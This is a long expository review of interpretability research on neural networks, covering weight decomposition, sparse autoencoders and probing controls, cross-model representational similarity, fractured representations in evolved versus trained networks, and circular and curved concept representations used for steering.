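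The 2025 review ends with the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A system that worked this way would perform a definite computation while its internal activity looked like noise to anyone without the key. Nobody suggests that ordinary training produces such a system, but the example shows that a computation need not leave a readable pattern.

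### Features of the activations and features of the model

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) turned these worries into a general argument in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. Methods such as SAEs look for a compact description of a layer's activity. Chughtai and Bushnaq call what these methods find "features of the activations". These are not guaranteed to match the "features of the model", the ones the model uses in its computations.

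In the simplest example, a network receives two numbers, x and y, which always lie on some complicated curve in the training data. The network treats them as unrelated, but its activity will still trace the curve, and an investigator might spend a long time explaining a shape that plays no part in what the network does. Real data contain more relationships of this sort than any network could learn to use. Fully explaining the activity could therefore be harder than fully explaining the network.

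The opposite mismatch arises when a layer represents red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. As in the earlier dictionary example, an SAE's penalty is lower when each object activates one latent ("red square") rather than two ("red" and "square"), so the SAE learns four combinations instead of the properties the model uses.

Another of their examples concerns a network that calculates x² from ten rectified units. Three are enough to see the point for whole numbers from 0 to 3. Let the units compute x, x − 1 and x − 2, with negative values set to zero, and let the output be unit 1 plus twice unit 2 plus twice unit 3:

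| x | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

Only the direction (1, 2, 2) affects the output, but about 95% of the variance in the activity lies along a different direction, roughly (1, 0.74, 0.33). We can identify (1, 2, 2) from the output weights, but not from the three columns of activity alone. The weights are easy to look up when there is one output, but a real layer may compute thousands of such functions on overlapping sets of units.

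Several readers replied that an intervention would expose a feature the model doesn't use, and that a description can be useful even if it divides things up differently from the model. For example, if you know the effects of "red square" and "red circle", you can work out the effect of "red". The authors answered that the same defence would work for single neurons, which describe the activity completely and were supposed to be the problem. They added that if an investigator has to study the later computation to find the right features, activity alone was not enough. They accept that their examples don't prove the approach hopeless, hence the "may" in the title. The examples are also invented, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

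### Taking apart the weights

If the activity mixes the data's structure with the model's, one response is to decompose the weights, which training alone determines. The interpretability company Goodfire argues that reading a model's activations does not explain the computations that produced them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) applied weight decomposition to a small but complete language model.

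Their method splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each with an input direction v and an output direction u. A piece takes the dot product of the incoming vector with v and adds that multiple of u to the output, so it adds nothing when the input is perpendicular to v. A layer that uses colour and shape separately could have one piece that responds to colour and another that responds to shape, whatever combinations of the two occur in the data.

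A matrix can be written as such a sum in endless ways, so the method needs rules for choosing one. An earlier version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), required that the pieces add up to the original weights, that as few as possible be necessary on any one input, and that each be as simple as possible. To identify the necessary pieces, a second network estimates the importance of every piece for every token. Removing the unimportant ones, wholly or in part and in any combination, must not change the model's output much.

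The phrase "in any combination" means that the output must stay the same whichever of the unimportant pieces are on or off. Suppose that a weight is 1, and a decomposition represents it as two pieces of size 1, one for recipes and one for novels, plus a remainder of −1 so that the total is correct. On a recipe, the recipe piece alone gives the correct output. The novel piece is supposed to be unimportant there, so leaving it on should make no difference. With both pieces on and the remainder off, however, the output doubles, and the decomposition fails the test. The earlier method tried combinations at random. The 2026 version also searches for the combinations that change the output most.

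The model had 67 million parameters and four layers. Braun and colleagues allowed for 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were used, and an average of 205 were needed for each token. Making eight times as many pieces available hardly changed the number used, whereas comparable methods based on activity split their features into ever narrower ones. The researchers also used what they had learned about the pieces to edit the weights by hand and change how the model predicts emoticons.

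The decomposition is still far from exact. The original model had a prediction error of 2.71. The error was 2.72 with all the pieces in place but 3.02 with only the clearly important ones, which is about as good as the model had been after 8% of its training. Removing the most damaging combinations of pieces was also much worse than removing random ones. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the disrupted model's predictions still resembled the original's, but after 160 steps they had nothing in common with them. Braun and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search would not be desirable, so it is unclear how much of this counts as failure. The method needed fewer parts than transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate a layer, for the same accuracy, but that advantage disappeared when both had the same training objective.

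In a summary of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* for other researchers, the team wrote that searching for damaging combinations had been important for finding the pieces that matter, which casts doubt on results from methods that skip this search. They also called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models people care about, according to a narration by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). Those models have hundreds or thousands of times as many parameters as the one in the paper, so it is not yet known whether the approach is ready for them.

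The method addresses Chughtai and Bushnaq's concern about unused structure well. If the network ignores a curve in the data, the curve has no effect on the output, so no piece is needed to account for it. The method addresses Heap and Bolukbasi's concerns less completely, because the importance of a piece still depends on the text used to estimate it, and researchers still name the piece by looking at examples that activate it. One reader of Chughtai and Bushnaq's essay had made the related point that nobody can tell from a classifier's weights whether it is safe without knowing what the two classes it separates are. Weights can show what a network does with its inputs, but data is needed to determine what those inputs mean.

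### Which control rules out what

No single test covers all these errors, but four inexpensive controls cover most of them:

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the same method to the same architecture with random weights | The pattern was readable without any training | Whether the trained network uses the pattern |
| Retrain the probe on randomly shuffled labels | The probe is so flexible, or the sample so small, that it could fit any labels | Whether training produced the pattern, since a probe on a random network can pass too |
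| Test the reading on text from a different source | The pattern belongs to one dataset, like the song titles of neuron 221 | Whether the pattern comes from the words alone, which are the same everywhere |
| Change the activity and check the output | The information is present but later layers ignore it | Whether another explanation would predict the same change |

What a control tests depends on which weights it randomises. Randomising all of them removes all learning, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest isolates the contribution of the later layers. The second control would be more informative for the chunks found in LLaMA, because the token alone may explain them.

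Interventions need the most care. Removing a component that matters may change nothing if the network has a backup route. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that changing the activity along a chosen direction can also switch on a route that the network doesn't normally use, making a wrong explanation appear correct. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues responded that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions.

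## Do networks trained on similar data form the same internal structure?

If a network's activity reflects its training data, two networks trained separately on similar data should develop similar activity. Researchers test this by comparing how each network arranges the same set of inputs. They can't compare the networks unit by unit, because unit 7 of one network has no special relation to unit 7 of another, and the networks may differ in size.

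### Four ways to place a cat

Suppose that four networks, each with two units, produce these activation vectors:

| | Network A | Network B | Network C | Network D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (3, 0) |
| Car | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Bus | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (3, 2) | (3, 1) |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap with A | | 1 | 1 | 0 |
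| CKA with A | | 1 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| Variance a linear map from A explains | | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nearest-neighbour overlap is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks, averaged over all inputs. Here k is 1, and the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog in A, B and C, but the car in D. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts each network's average vector, tabulates the dot products between all pairs of inputs, and takes the cosine similarity of the two networks' tables. Representational similarity analysis, an older method from neuroscience, also compares tables of pairwise similarities. The last row shows how well a linear map can predict one network's vectors from the other's.

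Representation B is representation A with its units swapped, so every measure gives the pair a perfect score. C keeps A's neighbours but changes the distances, and only CKA detects the change. D stretches one side of A's rectangle and shrinks the other, which changes every input's nearest neighbour, but a linear map from A still predicts D perfectly. A claim that two networks agree is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

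### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of objects. In the analogy, images and text are the shadows, and the events in the world that produce them are the objects.

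"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. The models that could solve more benchmark tasks were more alike in which images they represented close together, while the weaker models differed more from one another. The paper also compared language models given Wikipedia captions with vision models given the matching images. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the images.

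The overlap between language and vision was small, however, peaking at 0.16. With ten neighbours and about a thousand image-caption pairs, this means that the two models shared an average of 1.6 of an input's ten nearest neighbours. That is far above the 0.1 expected by chance, but most of the neighbours still differed. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this mismatch is noise or a real difference.

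They suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument based on the co-occurrence ratio that word2vec fits. If every event has one image and one description, and neither loses any information, then two images occur together exactly as often as their descriptions do. A model that fits its dot products to the logarithm of this ratio will therefore learn the same dot products from images as from descriptions. For example, the co-occurrence of colours in photographs gives a layout similar to the one found in language models, and both resemble human judgements of which colours are alike.

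Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, so the argument predicts only partial agreement. In line with this, Huh and colleagues found that longer, more detailed captions increased the agreement. Some content has no counterpart in the other medium, such as the experience of watching a total eclipse, which is hard to put into words, or a belief in freedom of speech, which is hard to photograph.

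Philosophical critics object mainly to the word "reality". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data, but denies that this establishes a single underlying reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also accepts shared semantic structure, but argues that representations can't converge to the proposed endpoint because it is a probability distribution over events, not a representation. The Reflection Hypothesis requires only the weaker claim that similar statistics produce similar arrangements.

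### Translation without a dictionary

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower but stronger claim about text embeddings, which are single vectors that summarise a passage, often for use in search. They conjectured that if two models share an objective and a kind of input, it is possible to learn to translate between their embeddings without any passage that both models have embedded. This is like aligning two unlabelled maps by matching their coastlines.

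The vec2vec method translates between two models' vectors through a shared space. For each model, it learns one network that maps vectors into this space and another that maps them out. During training, a further network learns to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, while the translator learns to produce vectors that this network misclassifies as genuine. Translating a vector into the other model's space and back must also return roughly the original, and translation must preserve the similarities between pairs of vectors. The translator learned from a million passages for each model, with no passage in both sets.

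Jha and colleagues then translated the embeddings of new passages and looked for the nearest genuine embedding among 8,192 candidates. The nearest one belonged to the right passage in 82–100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. Six of the 20 pairings were easy, because the untranslated vectors already matched the right passage at least 99% of the time. All six were between models built on BERT. In the other 14, the untranslated vectors almost never matched the right passage, so the translator must have found a correspondence between the shapes of the two collections.

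The translation was much less precise on unfamiliar text. In one pairing, translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 with the correct ones on ordinary questions and answers and 0.82 on medical records, but the share of correct matches dropped from 84% to 1%. The translated vector for a medical record was still in roughly the right place, but not close enough to distinguish that record from other medical records. Training was also unstable, and the researchers kept the best of several attempts.

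### Correcting the scores for chance

Similarity scores can rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies layer width as one of two causes. If two layers of d units contain independent random noise, their expected CKA over n inputs is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.11 for 128 units and 0.5 for 1,024 units. By contrast, the expected overlap between the k nearest neighbours of an input in two unrelated layers is k/(n − 1) at any width.

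The second cause is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers that could score high by chance, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, then repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They set a threshold, τ, at the score that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time. The corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where s is the raw score, or zero if s is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

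Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive to short distances showed no agreement after correction. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Networks A and C in the table agree in this way.

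The negative half of that conclusion may be premature. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed that the correction itself can remove a trend, because the best score on shuffled data also rises as a model's activity spreads over more dimensions. For the LLaMA-1 models, the correction turned a rising trend with model size (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85), and they could predict the drop from each model's activity alone. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, CKA still rose with model size after correction. They conclude that convergence in overall geometry remains an open question.

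Another 2026 study, *Back into Plato's Cave* by Koepke and colleagues, found that neighbour overlap collapses on larger sets of inputs. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to the measure. If k stays at ten as inputs are added, the ten nearest neighbours become much closer, so the models have to agree on finer distinctions. When k grew in proportion to the number of inputs, overlap stayed nearly stable in the settings they tested. This fits the medical-records result, where the models agreed on the neighbourhood but not on the individual record.

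Shuffling also tests only whether two arrangements are related, not whether learning is responsible. As with SAEs and probes, untrained networks can score well when given the same text. This is less of a problem when comparing representations of images and captions, which have no raw numbers in common, than when comparing two text models.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues found pairs of networks with almost identical outputs but radically different activity (*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, 2025). One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture shows the complete behaviour of one small network, which takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm altered and combined the networks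 that produced them. Visitors didn't have to aim for a particular picture, and over many generations they arrived at a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

For each of the three, Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then gave the same architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent, the standard method, to reproduce the picture. A hidden unit's activity also has one value for each pixel, so they could draw each unit's entire behaviour as a picture.

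A representation is called fractured if the network computes a single idea in several disconnected places, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. For example, a network might have to draw a symmetrical pattern with brightness 2|x|, where x is the horizontal distance from the centre line. It could compute |x| in one unit and double it. Or it could use one unit for the right half, max(0, x), and another for the left, max(0, −x), double each and add them. Both versions output 2 at x = 1 and at x = −1. If one output weight changes from 2 to 3, the first version outputs 3 at both points, while the second outputs 3 at one and 2 at the other. The second network is fractured because nothing in it represents the symmetry.

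Kumar and colleagues made the same kind of change to their networks. In the evolved skull network, changing single weights opened the mouth or made an eye wink, and the picture still looked like a skull. In the trained network, such changes distorted the skull in meaningless ways. Left-right symmetry appeared in the units' pictures from the early layers of the evolved network onward, but only at the output of the trained one. In the evolved apple network, changing one weight swung the stem without affecting the rest of the picture, whereas in the trained one, weights that changed the apple's size also altered its stem.

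Activity might look orderly across a population of units even when single units look chaotic, so the researchers also plotted the principal components of each layer's activity. The trained skull network looked slightly more orderly this way, but still far less orderly than the evolved one. Changing weights along random combinations of units gave the same contrast as changing them one at a time. Networks with only rectified units were also fractured. These checks make it unlikely that the disorder comes from looking at the wrong directions, although the principal components are only one of many possible sets of directions. A more direct test would compare the activation vectors for mirror-image pixels and look for a subspace where they match.

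The comparison is somewhat unfair to gradient descent. Small evolved networks had already drawn the target pictures, so a tidy solution was guaranteed to exist, and visitors had picked these three lineages from a vast number of shapeless blobs. Each trained network also saw only one picture, so its task didn't reward learning that skulls in general are symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on many skulls as a follow-up. Gradient descent may also not be the main cause of the difference. In an earlier experiment they cite, the same evolutionary algorithm produced bloated networks when given a Picbreeder image as a fixed target. Picbreeder's visitors had found symmetrical images long before the skull, and later generations inherited the symmetry.

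### Are large models fractured?

The evidence from large models is indirect. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to add up three pencils, two pens and four erasers, and it correctly answered nine in all three trials. Given the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, it answered ten every time. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. Such failures would be expected if a model had separate procedures for counting stationery and animals, but they could also arise if a single addition procedure received faulty input from the part of the model that reads the question.

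GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that it might have unified its procedures or covered more cases with separate ones. Neither success nor failure on such questions can therefore show whether a model has unified its procedures, and finding out requires examining its internals. They cite a few studies that did this. A transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello tracked the board with many narrow rules, some specific to one square, and language models add numbers partly by combining rough heuristics.

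Gradient descent does not always produce entangled representations. When Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on data from several independent processes, the models learned to represent the processes in separate subspaces. Unlike a network trained on one image of a skull, these models saw a great many examples, and their data divided cleanly into parts.

Later experiments on the Picbreeder images suggest that fracture depends on how a network is trained. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept only the evolved network's pattern of connections and trained new weights by gradient descent. The hidden units became partly symmetrical. The researchers also removed units that duplicated others in the same layer, retraining after each round. They scored the result by altering each remaining weight and asking a vision-language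 model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. Their method scored above zero for all three pictures, while three other pruning methods scored zero with the same number of weights. The score peaked at a particular depth for each picture and fell quickly on either side.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training objective instead. They trained a second network to compress and rebuild the hidden activity of the first, and rewarded the first for activity that was easy to compress. On the butterfly, this made the hidden units visibly more regular. They also tried the method on a transformer learning division modulo 97 (arithmetic on the whole numbers from 0 to 96, wrapping round at 97). In one ordinary run, the transformer memorised the training examples in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve new ones. Both versions used weight decay,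 a standard penalty on large weights, and the median run with the extra reward needed about a twelfth as many steps. The speed-up shows that regular activity can help a network to generalise, but not that large language models are fractured or that the same reward would help them.

### The same function with different activity

Kumar's networks show that very different activity can produce the same output. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much the hidden activity of a two-layer linear network, ŷ = W₂W₁x, can vary without changing its output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged but turns each hidden vector h into Qh.

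Networks A and D are related in this way. Suppose the task is to output 1 for vehicles and 0 for animals. The output layer multiplies unit 1 by 1/3 in A, and outputs unit 2's value unchanged in D. The two networks give identical answers, although the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog in one and the car in the other. Braun, Grant and Saxe found weights that solve a task about a hierarchy of items while the hidden vectors form the outline of an elephant. They also rearranged a rectified network that recognises handwritten digits so that its activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its answer for any training image.

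Some extra requirements on the weights remove this freedom. Consider one path through the network with input weight a and output weight b. The function depends only on the product ab, so a = 3 and b = 1/3 compute the same function as a = b = 1. But the sum of squares a² + b² is 9.1 in the first case and 2 in the second. If each weight is subject to random noise of variance σ², the output varies by about (a² + b²)σ² for an input of 1, so the balanced version is also more robust. Braun, Grant and Saxe proved more generally that, among all the weights that solve the task, those with the smallest sum of squares share a single table of similarities between inputs, which depends only on the data. The solutions most robust to noise in the weights also share a single table. The two tables can differ, but they are the same if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. In both cases the responses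 of individual units are still not determined, as in the network that learned about animals and plants.

Two networks can generalise equally well to new data and be equally robust to input noise, yet arrange their inputs differently, because both properties depend only on the product of the weight matrices, W₂W₁. Comparing internal activity can also make networks that compute different functions look similar. In simulations, how well one network's activity predicted another's depended more on which kind of solution each had than on whether they computed the same function.

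These results describe which solutions exist, not which ones training finds. Ordinary training seems to favour the constrained ones. The digit network, which started from small weights, had orderly, task-related activity until the researchers rearranged it, and weight decay directly penalises the sum of squared weights. This helps make precise Huh and colleagues' idea that a preference for simplicity drives convergence.

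### What the data fix and what training decides

The data seem to determine the coarse arrangement of inputs best. Models with different architectures, and even different kinds of input, agree on which inputs are neighbours far more often than chance, and this agreement increases as the models become more capable. Agreement on exact distances is less certain, and there is reason to expect less of it. Shi and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that two learners with different objectives can agree on the order of the distances but not on their sizes, because each learns the same relation on its own scale. The two targets for word vectors discussed earlier, the logarithm and M*, differ in this way. Several of their predictions failed in trained networks that don't satisfy the proofs' assumptions, so the theory is only a rough guide for large models.

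Much of a network's internal structure also depends on how it is trained. The starting weights and any penalty on their size affect whether representational similarities reflect the task. The order of learning, the wiring and the objective affect whether a network computes a property such as symmetry once or in several places, and a similarity score may not show the difference. In linear networks, it is largely arbitrary which units carry a pattern, and in other networks, units in the same layer can at least be swapped, along with their connections, without changing the output. An investigator therefore can't use the chunk for "cheese" in one model to determine which units to examine in another, even if both models place "cheese" near "butter".

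## Is a concept a direction or a curved surface?

Different networks place the same inputs near each other, but this doesn't show what shape a concept takes inside any one network. Most research on language models has looked for straight lines. Since 2024, several groups have found concepts arranged along curves, which require different methods for reading a network and changing its behaviour.

### Concepts as directions

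According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in activation space, and an activation vector h is a weighted sum of the directions of the few concepts present, as in the superposition example. One reads a concept's strength by projecting h onto its direction (the dot product divided by the direction's length). Adding the direction to h should also induce the concept in the model's output. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal condition, taken from earlier work by Park and colleagues:

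Pr(m = 1 | h + αv) > Pr(m = 1 | h)

Here m = 1 means the output has some attribute, such as being in French, v is the attribute's direction, and α is a positive number that sets how much of v to add.

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one mean activation vector from another. Suppose that three units respond as follows to two formal and two informal sentences:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
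|---|---|---|---|
| Formal sentence A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Formal sentence B | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Informal sentence A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Informal sentence B | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Formal mean minus informal mean | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Unit 2 varies a good deal, but equally in both groups, so its entry in the direction (2, 0, 1) is 0. A new informal sentence produces the vector (1.5, 4, 1), whose dot product with the direction is 4. The midpoint between the two means has a dot product of 5.5, so the new sentence falls on the informal side. Adding half the direction changes the vector to (2.5, 4, 1.5) and raises the dot product to 6.5, which is on the formal side. If later layers use this direction, the model should continue more formally. Researchers call this kind of intervention steering.

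Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, described a research programme of this kind that draws on cognitive neuroscience. They applied its methods to safety problems, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), divides the work into reading and control. To read a concept, researchers give the network contrasting pairs of inputs, such as the formal and informal sentences, and extract the difference in activity. To control the model, they change that activity. The method works with the whole population from the start, so researchers do not have to explain single neurons first.

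Directions work for a fair number of concepts. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), another survey, cites a direction that separates true statements from false ones across diverse topics, and linear representations of places and dates. With superposition, the number of features that a layer can store and make available to linear readers can grow exponentially with its number of neurons, according to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026). However, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) cites many reports that steering along a straight line makes text less fluent or has side effects.

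The linear representation hypothesis is hard to judge partly because its name covers several claims. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that it is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) dispute the claim that every concept lies along a line, but not the separate claim that activity is a sum of a few concepts.

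### Days and months in a circle

Suppose a model places the seven days evenly around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate. Some other directions give each day a different value, but none puts the days in calendar order, because the value along any direction rises and then falls around the circle.

Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. A location might be reducible, because latitude and longitude could be two separate features. Dog breeds might be too, because a model could give each breed its own direction and use one at a time. The two coordinates of a point on a circle are neither independent nor mutually exclusive. Knowing one narrows the other to at most two values, and when the days of the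 week are arranged on a circle, most have nonzero values for both.

Engels and colleagues used SAEs to find such features. Two dictionary entries are enough to span a circle's plane, but both would have to be active for most points, so an SAE's sparsity penalty favours many entries spread around the circle, with neighbours pointing in similar directions. They therefore grouped dictionary entries by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activity from one group at a time, and examined its shape. This produced circles for the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order, in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. When they ranked 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by irreducibility, the circles for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th. They found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and don't know whether few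 exist or their method missed them.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months correctly, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as it would by guessing, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

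For the intervention, Engels and colleagues trained a probe that maps the activity at the day's token to a point on a circle. They moved this point to the position of another day and replaced everything else in the vector with its average over all prompts. For example, moving Monday to Thursday should change the answer to "two days from Monday" from Wednesday to Saturday. In the early layers of both Mistral and Llama, moving the point shifted the scores of the two answers almost as much as transplanting the entire layer from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, they also tried points throughout the circle's plane, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

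Intervening on the circle also usually worked better than transplanting the five main components of the activity. That comparison is less informative, because the transplant left the rest of the vector unchanged, and the rest could still contain information about the original day.

These experiments show that the circle carries information about the starting day to later layers, but not that the model adds two days by moving around the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of one of the models Engels tested, uses ordinary addition instead. Asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

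Feucht and colleagues traced this to layer 18, where the month and the number of months combine at the last token. They found a calendar circle at the starting month's token throughout the network, but not reliably at the last token until layers 22–25. When they transplanted the relevant part of the activity from "6+8=" into questions about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Transplanting in the other direction made it output the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too large. The transplant often produced the correct sum even from month questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October (10+20=30).

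The addition still uses circles, but they have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than calendars. On the circle with period 10, for example, 4 and 14 have the same position, so the model needs a longer period to tell them apart. The researchers found 28 neurons in layer 18 that compute sums on these circles for days, months, hours and plain numbers. Someone who saw only the calendar circle could easily have inferred the wrong procedure.

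### How a model counts characters

In a different task, a model seems to use the curved shape itself. The task is to predict where lines break in text of limited width, such as many emails and source files. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, the width of the lines and the length of the next word, although its only input is a list of tokens. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, does this with prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

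The character count begins in attention heads, each of which gathers information from earlier tokens using its own weighting. A counting head puts its weight on the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads it over recent tokens. The weight on the line break indicates roughly how many tokens the line has so far. The head converts this to characters at about four per token and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. In the first layer, each head's output lies nearly along a straight line, but the outputs of several heads add up to a curve. Five of these heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across two layers reach 0.97.

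Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream for every count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions accounted for 95% of their variance. A probe along a single direction could still predict the count with an R² of 0.985, so accurate linear decoding does not show that a representation is a straight line. To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers replaced the activity in these six dimensions with the average for a different count, which changed whether the model started a new line.

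The model then compares the count with the line width, which it stores on a similar curve at the line-break tokens. A "boundary head" rotates one curve relative to the other and takes dot products between them, which determine how much weight the head gives to the line break.

A plain circle shows why this works. If each character corresponds to 2 degrees, a count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. When the head rotates all the counts forward by 16 degrees, 42 lines up with 50 and their dot product is 1, the maximum. A count of 20 moves to 56 degrees, and its dot product with the same width is only 0.72. The rotation also lines up a count of 92 with a width of 100, and it works the same way for any other width, so the head always responds most when eight characters remain.

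With one dimension, the attention head could only multiply the character count by the line width. A count of 42 and a width of 50 would give 2,100, while a count of 60 and a width of 100 would give 6,000, even though the first line has 8 characters left and the second has 40. On the circle, the response falls off slowly on either side of the maximum. The model's curve bends through more dimensions than the circle, which makes neighbouring counts easier to distinguish.

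A single boundary head can still be ambiguous. One gives similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remain. The model combines several heads with different rotations, and their summed outputs form a new curve, mostly within two dimensions, that represents the number of characters remaining.

Finally, the model compares the number of characters remaining on the line with the length of the predicted next word. It represents the two quantities in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. If 8 characters remain and the word needs 10, the combined vector falls on the side that favours a line break. On real data, a boundary fitted in three dimensions ranked a place with a line break above a place without one in 91% of comparisons.

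### Steering along the curve

If a concept lies on a curve, a straight path between two of its values leaves the curve. On the circle of days, Monday is at (1, 0) and Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43). The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.05, 0.22), which is only 0.22 from the centre and far from every day. The midpoint of the arc between them is on the circle, between Tuesday and Wednesday.

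Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, tested how steering across such a gap affects a model's beliefs. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched the distribution, so its activity must have contained estimates of the mean and the spread. For means between 300 and 700 and a standard deviation of 100, the activation vectors formed a curve.

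To move the model's estimate from 300 towards 500, they first used the difference between mean activations:

x′ = x + α(x̄₇₀₀ − x̄₃₀₀), with α = 0.5 for halfway

This raised the mean of the predictions but also made them much more spread out, so someone trying to change only the mean would also have changed the model's belief about the spread. Following a smooth curve through the average vectors for the intermediate means kept the spread much closer to 100. A wide spread can also occur naturally. When the real numbers switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to 700, the model's predictions widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

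Wurgaft and colleagues measured the gain on four tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions about days, months, letters and ages. They averaged the activation vectors for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The two ways of steering from h₀ to h₁ are

straight: h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

curved: h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

where t runs from 0 to 1, u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the endpoints along the curve, and s converts a position into an activation vector. They scored each path by how far the model's output probabilities strayed from those it produces without steering. Lower scores are better:

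| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

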